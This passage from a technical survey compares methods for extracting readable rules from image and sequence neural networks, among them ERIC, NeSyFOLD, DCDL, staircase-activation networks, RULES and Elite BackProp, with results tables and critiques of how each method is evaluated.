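| Driveway, highway, street | 88.1% | 78.0% | 36 | 197 |
| Forest, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 34 | 185 |

Individual losses ranged from 0.1 to 21.3 points. An accurate network doesn't guarantee accurate rules. Two networks with accuracies above 93% lost 4.4 and 17.2 points. The six sets that include streets lost an average of 12.7 points and the other four lost an average of 4.8, though it isn't clear why.

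The average loss was larger on the training images, about 17 points. It was smaller on new images mostly because the networks did much worse on them than on the training images, while the rules did only slightly worse.

The most accurate program distinguishes desert roads, forest roads and streets using 33 of the layer's 512 kernels. Its first rule is "if kernel 334 is active and kernel 500 is not, then street". Townsend and his co-authors named the kernels by looking at the images that activate them most. With these names, the rule becomes "if crowd and not grass, then street". The rule works, though it doesn't define a street, because the network only has to distinguish streets from desert and forest roads, where crowds are rare. It could fail badly if someone added a class such as "stadium".

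Another rule predicts "desert road" if the grass kernel is active and three tree kernels are not. It misclassifies a photograph of a forest road with grass beside it and only a few trees, and the network makes the same mistake. Townsend and colleagues suggest that there were too few trees to activate the tree kernels. They show three shared mistakes, which is a good sign that the rules follow the network, but they don't count how often the rules reproduce its errors. The M-of-N rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from DNA networks rarely reproduced the networks' errors, even though their overall fidelity was high.

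The translation of rules into words needs checking too. Two of the paper's translations don't match the rules it lists, and one of them gives the conclusion as "forest" instead of "street".

For the same three scenes, Townsend and his co-authors also extended the program backwards from layer 13 to cover layers 8 to 13. They kept the depth at 5 but raised the minimum share for a branch from 1% to 10% to limit the trees' growth. As they added layers, accuracy fell and the program grew exponentially. Each of the 33 kernels in the rules for layer 13 needs its own rules in terms of layer 12. Those rules mention further kernels, which need rules in terms of layer 11, and so on. ERIC keeps these intermediate kernels in the program instead of replacing them with their rules, so the growth must slow once all 512 kernels in a layer have rules. By then, however, the program is far too long to read.

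### Default rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD uses only the last convolutional layer. It records the binarised kernel outputs in a table, with one row per training image and one column per kernel, and gives this table to a rule learner called FOLD-SE-M. The resulting program replaces all the later layers.

FOLD-SE-M is the version for several classes of an algorithm that Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, designed for ordinary tables. It learns default rules, which hold unless an exception applies. Their example is about birds. Birds fly, unless they are penguins, but imaginary "super-penguins" do fly. As rules:

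- if X is a bird and not an abnormal bird, X flies;
- if X is a penguin and not an abnormal penguin, X is an abnormal bird;
- if X is a super-penguin, X is an abnormal penguin.

To learn a rule for streets, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Start with a rule that calls every image a street.
2. Add the literal that best separates streets from other images. Continue until the number of wrong images per correct one is below a limit, called the ratio.
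3. If the rule still covers some wrong images, swap the roles. The wrong images become the ones to describe and the streets become the ones to avoid. Learn exceptions in the same way, with exceptions of their own if necessary.
4. Set aside the images that the finished rule covers and start on the next rule. Drop any rule that covers less than a minimum share of the training images, called the tail.

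Step 2 needs a score for each possible literal. Suppose the literal is true for tp streets and fp other images, and false for fn streets and tn other images. The score is

tp × fp / (tp + fp)² + tn × fn / (tn + fn)²,

and the lowest score wins. Each term measures how mixed one side of the split is, with zero for a side that has only one kind of image. The usual Gini index would weight each side by its number of images, but this formula doesn't.

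The difference can change which literal is selected. With four images of streets and four of forests, a literal that is true for one street and no forests scores 0 + 12/49, or about 0.24. One that is true for three streets and one forest scores 3/16 + 3/16, or about 0.38, so the formula selects the first literal, which has the lower score. With weights, the scores would be 0.21 and 0.19, and the second would be selected, as it also would by information gain. The formula therefore favours literals that pick out a pure group, even a small one.

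Wang and Gupta tested the formula in ordinary decision trees on 19 datasets, where the trees were about the same size as with information gain. But in the predecessor of their algorithm, which also learns default rules, the formula greatly reduced the number of rules and literals without loss of accuracy. They leave the reason to further study.

### Reading one program

In a 2023 workshop paper, Padalkar and colleagues give a program for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens. The number in each name distinguishes kernels with the same label. The names "sink1" and "mirror1" are shortened here from longer labels that list several objects.

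1. If cabinet1, and none of the exceptions A, B and C holds, then kitchen.
2. If bed1, then bedroom.
3. If sink1, then bathroom.
4. If bathtub1 and not cabinet3 and not sink1, then bathroom.
5. If bed2 and not mirror1, then bedroom.
6. If cabinet7, then kitchen.

The exceptions are:

- A holds if neither cabinet4 nor cabinet8 is active.
- B holds if bed1 is active and cabinet2 is not.
- C holds if sink1 is active and neither cabinet5 nor cabinet6 is.

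The first class rule that applies determines the answer. Suppose a photograph activates only cabinet1, cabinet4 and bed1. Exception A fails because cabinet4 is active, but B holds, so rule 1 doesn't apply. Rule 2 applies, so the answer is "bedroom". If cabinet2 were also active, B would fail. C would fail too, because sink1 is inactive, so rule 1 would apply and the answer would be "kitchen".

Padalkar and colleagues paraphrase rule 1 to mean that a kitchen has cabinets, no bed, and no combination of countertop, toilet and sink. The example shows that this is too strict, since an active bed kernel doesn't rule out a kitchen when cabinet2 is active. The exact condition depends on which of six cabinet kernels are active. The names don't show how cabinet2 differs from cabinet5, so a reader who wants to follow the rule precisely has to look at what each kernel responds to.

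Exceptions make the rule set much shorter. Rule 1 and its exceptions have 11 literals in total. Without exceptions, the same condition would need 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 rules with four literals each, or 48 literals. The logic is identical, so a smaller literal count partly reflects more compact notation. But the reader then has to work out double negatives such as "not (neither cabinet4 nor cabinet8)".

The program tries the rules in order, so "if cabinet7, then kitchen" applies only to images that the first five rules have missed. The rules at the top cover the most images and usually make the most sense, while those at the bottom cover the remaining images. In Padalkar and colleagues' program for bathrooms and bedrooms, "if not bed3, then bathroom" comes directly before "if not bed3, then bedroom", so the second rule can never take effect.

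The s(CASP) solver can run the program on a single image and list the literals behind the answer, so a reader doesn't need the whole program. For one photograph of a forest road, it lists an active tree kernel, no evidence of a house, and no evidence of an exception because a second tree kernel is also active.

People can also add rules by hand. Padalkar and colleagues trained a network on deserts, highways and lakes, then used kernels in its program to write the rule "if sand and water, then beach". The rule held for 690 of 1,000 photographs of beaches, a class the network had never learned. They applied the rule only to beaches, so the result doesn't show how many photographs of lakes or deserts would also satisfy it.

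### NeSyFOLD compared with ERIC

Padalkar and colleagues compared ERIC and NeSyFOLD on seven sets of images: four sets of rooms and road scenes with two or three classes, two larger sets of rooms, and one set of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The network column gives the accuracy of the VGG16 networks they trained for NeSyFOLD. In the other columns, ERIC's figure comes first and NeSyFOLD's second.

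| Images | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89%, 92% | 89%, 93% | 52, 28 |
| The same and kitchen | 94% | 81%, 84% | 82%, 85% | 118, 49 |
| Desert, forest, street | 96% | 90%, 92% | unknown, 94% | 127, 26 |
| Desert, driveway, highway | 89% | 75%, 79% | unknown, 83% | 176, 60 |
| Five kinds of room | 85% | 63%, 64% | 65%, 67% | 171, 131 |
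| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 36%, 42% | 39%, 46% | 208, 131 |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 73%, 75% | 73%, 75% | 626, 418 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are 1 to 6 points more accurate than ERIC's on every set and have 43% fewer literals on average. The paper reports an average fidelity of 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, but ERIC's average leaves out two sets for which its fidelity is unknown. On the five sets with both figures, NeSyFOLD averages 73% and ERIC 70%.

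Even the small gain in accuracy may not come from the rule learner. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its results from the papers about it. For the road scenes, ERIC's networks were trained from scratch, whereas NeSyFOLD's were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and were more accurate. Each system lost about 4 points of accuracy relative to its own network on desert, forest and street. On desert, driveway and highway, ERIC lost 8.6 points and NeSyFOLD lost 10.

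For the ten room classes, NeSyFOLD learned its rules from only the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. In the workshop paper, which doesn't mention this selection, NeSyFOLD's accuracy on the same classes was 20%, compared with 36% for ERIC. ERIC was also more accurate on MNIST, at 92% to 91%, which the later comparison leaves out.

The difference in size is more consistent. An appendix by Padalkar and colleagues covers the eight other sets of three road scenes. Across all ten sets, NeSyFOLD's programs averaged 52 literals and ERIC's averaged 178. NeSyFOLD was more accurate on eight of the ten, and the two exceptions were the sets on which ERIC's rules had almost matched its networks.

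None of these studies ran both learners on the same binarised table. NeSyFOLD also changed the norm, the threshold formula and the training of the network, so the results can't show how much of the difference comes from default rules. Across the seven sets in the table, NeSyFOLD used 63 kernels and ERIC used 71, so a person who has to interpret the kernels saves less work than the literal counts suggest.

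Both systems do badly with many classes. With two kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules were 5 points less accurate than the network. The gap was 21 points with five kinds and 28 with ten. With ten, the rules disagreed with the network on more than half of the images, so they can't explain the network. Padalkar and colleagues blame the larger number of kernels that the rules need, since binarising each one loses information. The programs also become hard to follow. One program for five kinds of room has nine class rules and 50 rules for exceptions, nested up to four deep.

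### Trees and other rules over VGG features

Other work suggests that the loss comes from the form of the rules rather than from a lack of information in the last convolutional layer. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, replaced the dense layers of a VGG16 network with a tree. The network classified photographs from 16 ImageNet classes, such as goldfish, lions and fire engines, with an error of 6.79%. The tree uses the unbinarised activations of the 8,192 neurons in the last convolutional layer, and each of its tests compares a weighted sum of some of these activations with a threshold.

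| Classifier on top of the convolutional layers | Test error | Nodes in the tree | Neurons used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own dense layers | 6.79% | | 8,192 |
| Tree with weighted sums | 7.90% | 39 | 1,366 |
| Tree with weighted sums, simpler | 9.56% | 31 | 408 |
| Ordinary tree, one neuron per test | 21.2% | 1,381 | 619 |

The tree with weighted sums lost about one point despite having 16 classes, so a large number of classes doesn't by itself prevent a small tree from matching a network. The ordinary tree lost more than 14 points even though it could choose a separate threshold for every test, which suggests that better thresholds alone would not close the gap. The comparison with ERIC is inexact because these trees use neurons at single positions rather than whole kernels, which puts tests on one neuron at a disadvantage.

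Weighted sums are much harder to read. The 39-node tree has 19 tests, which must use an average of at least 72 neurons each. Even so, people can interpret the structure of the simpler tree, which groups the classes largely by their surroundings. Vehicles seen on roads are in one branch, and ships, killer whales and coral reefs are in another. As with ERIC's crowds and grass, the classifications seem to depend partly on the background.

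Hada and colleagues also checked that the neurons in the tree affect the network's output. They used the tree to choose neurons to switch off, then ran the original dense layers on the altered activations. By controlling around 200 neurons, they could make the network give almost any image a class of their choice. In another test, they replaced each neuron with a mixture of all the neurons before growing the tree. When they forced this tree to use few inputs, its error rose to 11.3%, which suggests that small groups of individual neurons are meaningful units in this layer.

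*Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (2018) builds a tree over the kernels of the top convolutional layer and explains each prediction by how much each kernel contributed to it. It too keeps numerical values, whereas ERIC keeps only "true" and "false".

In *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pears and Sharma (2025) recovered the shape and position that a norm discards. They retrained the last layers of VGG16 until only two or three kernels were ever active. They then enlarged each kernel's grid to the size of the image and drew a rectangle around the brightest 5%. A small decision tree used the rectangle's area, perimeter and proportions, and the quarter of the image it lay in.

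On photographs of cats and dogs, the tree was 87.6% accurate and the network 93.1%. On celebrity portraits, a similar tree distinguished men from women with 89.6% accuracy. The 5.5-point loss of accuracy on cats and dogs is close to NeSyFOLD's 5-point loss on bathrooms and bedrooms, although the two methods describe a kernel in very different ways.

Their short rules also show how easily a tree can be mistranslated. One rule classifies an animal as a dog if the face region's aspect ratio is above 0.644 and as a cat otherwise. The other classifies it as a cat if the ratio is at most 0.644 and the area is at most 757.5, and as a dog otherwise. An animal with a low ratio and a large area is therefore a cat by the first rule but a dog by the second rule and by the tree itself.

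### Choosing the layer and the depth

The last convolutional layer is the sensible place to start. It gave the highest accuracy in the ERIC experiments, and it leaves the smallest part of the network for the rules to approximate. Using an earlier layer won't shorten the program, at least in VGG16, where layers 8 to 13 all have 512 kernels and Townsend and colleagues found that the choice of layer had almost no effect on program size. Chaining several layers is useful only for finding out what makes a particular kernel active, and building trees for that kernel alone would avoid most of the increase in program size.

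Greater depth improves fidelity but makes the extracted program longer. In ERIC, a depth of 5 allows up to six literals per rule, and the best programs averaged between 5 and 5.5 literals. Each further level can double the number of rules. Accuracy and fidelity were still rising at depth 5, the deepest that Townsend and his co-authors tried, so greater depth might improve accuracy further. They chose the depth on validation images and reported results on separate test images, so the choice of depth did not inflate the results.

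NeSyFOLD uses the ratio and the tail instead of depth. For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, Padalkar and colleagues usually set the ratio to 0.8 and the tail to 0.005, so a rule had to cover about 60 of the 12,000 training images. This gave an average of 49 literals and 84% accuracy. The 19-literal program described above used a ratio of 0.5 and a tail of 0.01, and was 80% accurate. A higher ratio lets a default rule cover more wrong images, which its exceptions must then exclude. For the ten kinds of room, the ratio was 10, which allows ten wrong images for every correct one before any exceptions apply.

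If fidelity is still low when the program is too long to read, increasing the depth is the wrong solution. The test with simple classifiers described earlier can show whether binarisation is the cause. If it isn't, the class probably depends on a weighted combination of many kernels, which short rules express badly.

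## Networks designed so that their units translate into rules

Binarising an ordinary network's activations loses information. The alternative is to build a network whose neurons output only a few values from the start. Early decompositional methods assumed nearly binary hidden neurons, as *NN2Rules* (2022) points out. El Mekkaoui and colleagues use the term "intrinsic" for methods that simplify the network itself so that it maps to rules more directly.

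### Binary networks

In a binary neural network, every neuron outputs one of two values, although its weights can be ordinary numbers. *Rule Extraction From Binary Neural Networks With Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2021) extracts rules from such networks with a method called the Deep Convolutional DNF (disjunctive normal form) Learner, or DCDL.

Binary neurons are awkward to train because training normally depends on how a slight change in each weight would change the error, and a slight change almost never flips a neuron's value. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, keeps the abrupt step between the neuron's two values when computing the network's output, but replaces it with a straight line when computing how to change the weights.

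The input also has to be binary, so Burkhardt and colleagues use dithering, which turns a grey picture into black and white dots whose density reproduces the shades, as in newspaper print. They tried seven dithering algorithms and found no significant difference in the network's performance.

A table with one row for every combination of inputs describes a binary neuron completely, and one could write it as an exact formula. But a neuron with a 5-by-5-pixel patch as its input has 2²⁵ combinations, or about 33.6 million rows. DCDL therefore searches for a formula with a fixed number of conjunctions, k, that matches the neuron on as many examples as possible:

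1. Start with k random conjunctions.
2. Pick a random example on which the formula is wrong.
3. If the formula should be true for this example, take the conjunction that comes closest to fitting it and delete the literals that don't fit.
4. If the formula should be false, take a conjunction that the example satisfies and add a literal that it doesn't satisfy, choosing the one that removes the most errors.
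5. Repeat, and keep the formula with the fewest errors on validation images.

Steps 3 and 4 replace each of these choices half the time with a random one. The literals are exact because no threshold has discarded anything, but the formulas are still approximations.

### Convolutional rules

DCDL learns one formula per kernel and applies it at every position in the image, as the network does with the kernel. The literals refer to places within the patch, not fixed pixels, so "the centre pixel is white and the pixel to its left is black" detects the left edge of a white stroke anywhere in the image. DCDL doesn't need to learn a formula for max pooling, because the largest of several binary values is their "or".

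The first-layer formulas take the dithered image as input. Each later formula takes the outputs of the formulas below it and is trained to reproduce the network's real activations, so, unlike DeepRED's trees, it can partly compensate for errors in the earlier formulas.

Burkhardt and colleagues tested DCDL on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks had two convolutional layers and had to distinguish one class from all the others, with half the images coming from that class. For comparison, the researchers ran a pedagogical version of the same search. DCDL had higher fidelity on all three datasets, with the largest difference on CIFAR-10. Its fidelity was also higher when decision trees replaced the search in both versions.

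Using the hidden layers improved the rules' agreement with the network more than their accuracy. DCDL and the pedagogical rules were about equally accurate on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and DCDL was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10. The networks were more accurate than any of the rules. Every classifier, including the network, performed poorly on CIFAR-10, and Burkhardt and colleagues think dithering is partly to blame.

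One can draw a conjunction as a small picture, with white for pixels that must be on, black for pixels that must be off and grey for the rest. With a small k, the rules often depended on a single pixel. With a large k, there were too many pictures to look at, so Burkhardt and colleagues added them up into one image per class. These images resemble blurred digits and clothes, but they no longer show which pixels must occur together. They come from kernels as large as the whole input image, because smaller ones gave nothing interpretable on MNIST. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a person can read small convolutional rules. Burkhardt and colleagues concede that the formulas are too large to inspect by eye on real data, and they see more promise in verifying them by computer.

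### Staircase activations

Guido Bologna and his co-authors allow neurons to output more than two values. In the first layer of their networks, each neuron is connected to a single input, and each input to a single neuron. Each of these neurons has a staircase activation function, typically with 50 or 100 steps. If two values of an input fall on the same step, the rest of the network receives the same number for both. The network's answer can therefore change only where an input moves from one step to the next, and the first layer's weights determine exactly where that happens.

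*Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that has one input, x, and one hidden neuron, which outputs 1 if x is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The output neuron multiplies this value by 10 and subtracts 6, giving 4 when x is above 3 and −6 otherwise. The rules "if x is above 3, then triangle" and "if x is at most 3, then circle" describe the network exactly.

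With several inputs, the thresholds form boundaries parallel to the axes and divide the input space into boxes. The network gives the same answer everywhere in a box, and a conjunction describes each box, such as "x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is above 5". An ordinary neuron might instead switch on when x₁ + x₂ is above 1. That boundary is slanted, so rules about single inputs can only approximate it.

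A complete list of boxes would match a staircase network exactly, but 784 pixels with 50 steps each give more than 10¹³⁰⁰ boxes. The extraction algorithms therefore look for a much smaller set of rules that covers the training images.

An existing network can gain exact thresholds without retraining and with almost no loss of accuracy. Bologna and Fossati (2020), in *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, inserted a staircase layer, which rounds activations, between the convolutional and dense layers of a trained MNIST network. Its accuracy fell from 99.39% to 99.31% with 50 steps, and to 99.36% with 100.

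### From kernels to pixels in two steps

Bologna and Fossati then extract the rules in two steps:

1. Find rules that predict the class from the outputs of the convolutional part. In the MNIST network, these are 512 numbers, one for each of 16 positions in each of 32 kernels.
2. For each of these rules, label every training image by whether it satisfies the rule, and find rules about pixels that predict this label.

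The second step replaces a whole antecedent at once, as ECLAIRE does. To keep the link with the network, Bologna and Fossati build the first rule into extra neurons on top of the convolutional layers, one for each literal and one for the "and". They also add a staircase layer over the pixels to supply the thresholds.

On MNIST, the first step produced 1,570 rules about kernel outputs, with an average of 11.6 literals and a fidelity of 98.3%. The second step increased the number of rules. For example, one rule for the digit 1 covered 2,479 training images and led to 157 pixel rules, and one for the digit 8 covered 496 images and led to 218. Bologna and Fossati give no fidelity for the pixel rules, so the 98.3% applies only to the rules from the first step.

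They also used photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions, reduced to 28-by-28 grey pixels. The first step gave 222 rules with a fidelity of 94.5% and an accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 81.8% accuracy for the network. C4.5 trees trained directly on the pixels averaged 70.9%. One rule for malignant lesions led to 67 pixel rules. The first nine that they illustrate each cover only three or four training images.

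Some pixel rules were still informative. One rule for benign lesions depended on pixels in the top left corner, far from the lesion. Many of the benign photographs are dark there, and Bologna and Fossati suspect this results from how the pictures were taken.

### Rules over pixels and patches

The FidexGlo algorithm in *Fidex and FidexGlo* extracts rules that map pixels directly to classes. The network has a staircase layer that stays fixed during training, placed after the input, and ordinary layers above it. For each training image, the algorithm starts with an empty rule and keeps adding the pixel threshold that most improves fidelity, until the network gives the same answer for every training image that satisfies the rule. It then ranks the rules by how many images they cover and keeps them in that order until they cover the whole training set. The thresholds come from inside the network,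 but the algorithm treats everything above the first layer as a black box, so it is closer to a pedagogical method than the two-step technique is.

In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) add literals about small regions to those about single pixels. They train one network to estimate the probability of each class from a patch, usually 7 by 7 pixels, and its position. A second network receives these probabilities and the original image, and FidexGlo extracts rules about both.

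One of their rules for the digit 0 requires three patches to look enough like part of a 0 and one pixel to be dark. It covers 3,362 training images and makes no mistakes on the training or test images. A rule for 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like a 9 and one near the bottom not to look like an 8. This rule is much closer to how a person would explain the difference.

The next table gives the test results from all three studies. The face images show happy and other expressions, and the building images show walls with and without cracks.

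| Images | Literals about | Network accuracy | Fidelity | Rule accuracy | Rules | Literals per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | kernel outputs | 99.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 1,570 | 11.6 |
| Skin lesions | kernel outputs | 81.8% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 222 | 6.9 |
| MNIST | pixels | 99.5% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 6,064 | 5.6 |
| Faces | pixels | 90.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 6,765 | 4.4 |
| Buildings | pixels | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 1,104 | 14.2 |
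| MNIST | pixels and patches | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 1,825 | 3.2 |
| Faces | pixels and patches | 92.5% | 91.5% | 86.2% | 7,277 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels and patches | 92.7% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 22,233 | 4.0 |

Patches cut the number of rules on MNIST by more than two thirds and raised fidelity. They didn't help on faces, where the patch network's accuracy was 75.29%. That is exactly the share of test faces that aren't happy, so the network had probably learned to give the same answer for every patch.

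The fidelity figures are calculated generously. If rules for different classes fire on the same image, FidexGlo keeps only those that agree with the network. Boutay and colleagues also count an image as agreement if no rule fires, which happened for 24.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images. When at least one rule fired, the rules agreed with the network on only about 69% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 90% of face images and 99% of MNIST images.

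Literals tied to a fixed position work less well on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits and cropped faces are always in roughly the same place, but a truck can be anywhere in a photograph and at any angle. The average CIFAR-10 rule covered only six of the 50,000 training images, and there was almost one rule for every two images. The patch literals were also harder to understand. One rule for trucks requires a patch at the front of the truck to look like a frog, probably because of its colours.

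Extraction is also slow, taking about 52 hours on 48 processors for CIFAR-10. *Fidex and FidexGlo* gives 13 hours on 128 processors as an example for pixel rules. The thousands of rules are too many for a person to read, although any one of them would take only seconds.

### A network whose neurons are parts of rules

Rules are easier to read when the inputs already have names. *What Comes Next and Why* (Bauerschmidt, Valera and Vreeken, 2026) presents a network called RULES that predicts the next event in a sequence, such as a customer's next purchase. Each neuron in its first hidden layer is a predicate, a statement that a certain event happened within a certain period, such as "the customer bought a computer case 1 to 43 days ago". Each neuron in the second hidden layer is an antecedent, which joins some of the predicates with "and". For each possible next event, the output layer adds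 up the scores from the active antecedents.

The neurons start out smooth so that ordinary training works, then gradually become binary. The main tool is a logistic function with its input divided by a "temperature". For an input of 0.5, the output is 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the neuron becomes a true-or-false switch.

Reading off a rule then takes three steps. Bauerschmidt and colleagues give an example with four products:

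1. Find the event for each predicate neuron, which is the one with the largest weight. One neuron has weights of 2.7 for a computer case, 0.7 for a power supply, 0.2 for a motherboard and −2.1 for a processor, so it stands for the case. Its learned period is 1 to 43 days.
2. Find the predicates with positive weights in an antecedent neuron. One such neuron combines the case with "a processor 2 to 21 days ago".
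3. Keep the events with the highest scores as the consequent. This antecedent gives 2.4 to a power supply and 2.3 to a motherboard. Both are above the cut-off, set here at 90% of the highest score.

The rule is "if a case 1 to 43 days ago and a processor 2 to 21 days ago, then a motherboard or a power supply". The antecedent is exactly what the neuron computes, but the consequent is a simplification because the network uses the scores themselves.

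Pruning adds the scores of any always-on antecedent to the output layer's constants, then removes neurons that are always on or always off. If an antecedent contains the same event with two periods, one inside the other, pruning removes the wider one as redundant. It also merges antecedents with identical predicates and adds their scores. None of these steps changes the predictions on the data used for pruning. A further refinement narrows the periods and removes predicates that made no difference on the training data. Bauerschmidt and colleagues then put the refined antecedents back into the network and retrain only the output layer, which raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it on others.

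They also trained a second version, RUNES, which keeps the rules fixed and adds a transformer to correct their scores. The table gives the share of next events that each model predicted correctly.

| Events | Rules | RULES | RUNES | Transformer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public holidays | 26 | 97.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Notes in Bach chorales | 33 | 21.0% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| Authors of changes to a program | 51 | 19.6% | 18.3% | 20.1% |
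| Steps in a steel mill | 77 | 34.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Amazon purchases | 42 | 6.5% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

RULES nearly matched the transformer on two datasets, but had less than half its accuracy on the steel mill and Amazon datasets. A simple model that looks up what usually follows the last few events did better than RULES on the steel mill data, with 67.6% accuracy, but it amounts to 9,583 rules.

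RUNES recovers most of the accuracy by adding a transformer that people can't interpret. On Amazon, no rule was active for 83% of the test predictions, so the rules could not explain them. Where rules were active, the transformer made a correct prediction wrong in 3% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 17%, averaged over four of the datasets.

### What the restrictions cost

These designs lose accuracy at different stages. RULES loses it in training, because a few dozen conjunctions can't capture everything a transformer learns. Staircase networks lose almost none in training, but their rules lose some when the search has to summarise a huge number of boxes. DCDL loses some at both stages, since dithering removes detail from the input and the formulas only approximate the neurons.

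The restrictions also limit where each design applies. RULES accepts one event at a time from a fixed list, and its rules can differ between training runs. A binary network must be trained as a binary network from the start, so its rules explain that new network rather than an ordinary one already in use. The staircase layer of Bologna and Fossati avoids this problem. One can also prove that rules are equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network, or train an ordinary network to rely on fewer neurons.

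For images, exact thresholds don't make the rules readable. Rules about pixels run to thousands. Rules about kernels are shorter in total, but each kernel needs a name, which a pixel doesn't. A restricted design is most useful when each input already means something to the reader, as a purchase or a blood test does, and when a small set of rules comes close to the accuracy of an unrestricted network.

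## Training a network so that its rules need fewer neurons

Ordinary training adjusts a network only to reduce its errors. The error can be the same whether the score for "street" comes from two kernels or a hundred, and whether a kernel's norm is far from its threshold or right next to it. Both differences greatly affect the rules, so researchers have changed the training to make each class depend on a few kernels, preferably ones that are clearly on or clearly off.

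### Why ordinary training gives long rules

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "street" if the norms of ten kernels add up to more than 40, and binarisation counts a kernel as active if its norm is above 5. One photograph gives a norm of 4.8 for every kernel, which makes 48, so the network classifies it as "street". Another gives 6 for four kernels and 0 for the rest, which makes 24, so the network classifies it as something else. After binarisation, the second photograph has four active kernels and the first has none, because binarisation discards the ten small contributions that together made the network classify it as "street".

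Lower thresholds would fix the errors on these two photographs but wouldn't shorten the rules. If "street" means that at least six of the ten kernels are active, the M-of-N rule expands into 210 conjunctions. A class that depended on only two kernels would need just one or two rules.

*Elite BackProp*, by Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, points to redundancy as another cause. Several kernels in an ordinary network may respond to the same thing. Their norms are similar but not identical, so one kernel can be just above its threshold when its near-duplicate is just below. A rule learner can use such differences to fit the training images, and the rules then include both kernels.

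### Elite BackProp

Their method, also called Elite BackProp, adds a penalty to the usual classification error. It applies to one layer, here the last convolutional layer, and takes the average over a kernel's grid as its activation. During training, it works as follows:

1. For each class, keep a running total of every kernel's activation on images of that class.
2. Make the K kernels with the highest totals the "elite" of the class.
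3. Give every other kernel a weight for the class, equal to its total divided by the lowest total in the elite.
4. For each image, multiply the activation of every non-elite kernel by its weight for the image's class. Add up the products, multiply the sum by a constant, λ, and add the result to the error.

Suppose K is 2 and four kernels have totals of 90, 80, 60 and 8 for "street". The first two are the elite and incur no penalty. The third has a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and the fourth has a weight of 8/80 = 0.1. If both have an activation of 4 on a photograph of a street, the third adds 3 to the sum and the fourth adds 0.4. For the same activation, the penalty is therefore largest for kernels ranked just below the elite. A kernel that barely responds to streets gets a weight near 0, which contradicts Kasioumis and colleagues' description of the weight as the probability that the kernel is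 inactive for the class.

A kernel can belong to the elite of several classes. For example, trees appear in photographs of forest roads, highways and streets, and Kasioumis and colleagues prefer that these three classes share one tree kernel rather than each have its own.

They tested the method with VGG16 on those three scenes and on six kinds of animal, and extracted the rules with decision trees. On the road scenes, the penalty raised the rules' fidelity from 82% to 90% and their accuracy from 79% to 84%, while the number of different kernels in the rules fell from 44 to 12. On the animals, fidelity rose from 58% to 73% and the number of kernels fell from 54 to 26. The networks themselves became 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate.

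One comparison method keeps each kernel's average activation low regardless of class. On the road scenes, it made the activations almost exactly as sparse as Elite BackProp did, and the rules used only 19 kernels. But the rules were 79% accurate, no better than those from the ordinary network. The gain in accuracy seems to depend on which kernels are active for which class, not just on how few are active.

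In principle, training could cancel out the penalty by making all the activations small and the next layer's weights large. The thresholds would shrink along with the activations, so the rules would still need as many neurons. Kasioumis and colleagues recommend limiting the next layer's weights to prevent this, although doing so made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

Padalkar and colleagues combined Elite BackProp with NeSyFOLD in 2024. They trained their existing networks for another 50 epochs (passes through the training images) with the penalty. K was 20 for the set with ten kinds of room and for the traffic signs, and 5 for the other sets. Averaged over the seven sets, the rules shrank from 120 literals to 36 and used 20 different kernels instead of 63. Accuracy rose from 75% to 78% and fidelity from 78% to 80%. Two thirds of the gain in accuracy came from the traffic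 signs, where the results had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs. On the other six sets, accuracy changed by between −1 and 3 points, so the reliable benefit is shorter rules at about the same accuracy.

### Pushing each kernel towards on or off

Elite BackProp reduces the number of kernels that matter, but an elite kernel's norm can still fall close to its threshold. The 2025 training method of Padalkar and colleagues, which narrowed the gap between network and rules to about 3 points, gives every kernel a target for every image:

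1. Assign K kernels to each class, and calculate each kernel's threshold with NeSyFOLD's formula.
2. For each image, subtract the threshold from the kernel's norm and apply the logistic function. This gives a number s between 0 and 1.
3. Set the target t to 1 if the kernel is assigned to the image's class, and to 0 if not.
4. Calculate −[t log s + (1 − t) log(1 − s)] and average it over all images and kernels. This average is the sparsity loss.

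The network then trains to minimize the classification error plus five times the sparsity loss. If a kernel's norm is 2 above its threshold, s is 0.88. The kernel then adds 0.13 to the sum averaged in step 4 if it belongs to the image's class, but 2.13 if it doesn't. By the end of training, most values of s should be close to 0 or 1, so rounding them loses little information.

K, the number of kernels assigned to each class, was 5 for the datasets with two or three classes and 20 for the ten kinds of room and the 43 traffic signs. The signs need 860 assignments but there are only 512 kernels, so some signs have to share kernels.

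Padalkar and colleagues compared five versions of the training. In two, they assigned each class the kernels that were most active on it, either halfway through training or at the start, when the network had been trained only on ImageNet. In the other three, they assigned kernels at random. In one of these three, they trained on the sparsity loss without the classification error, and in another they left out the thresholds, which gave the poor results described earlier. The table gives averages over the seven sets of images.

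| Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Literals |
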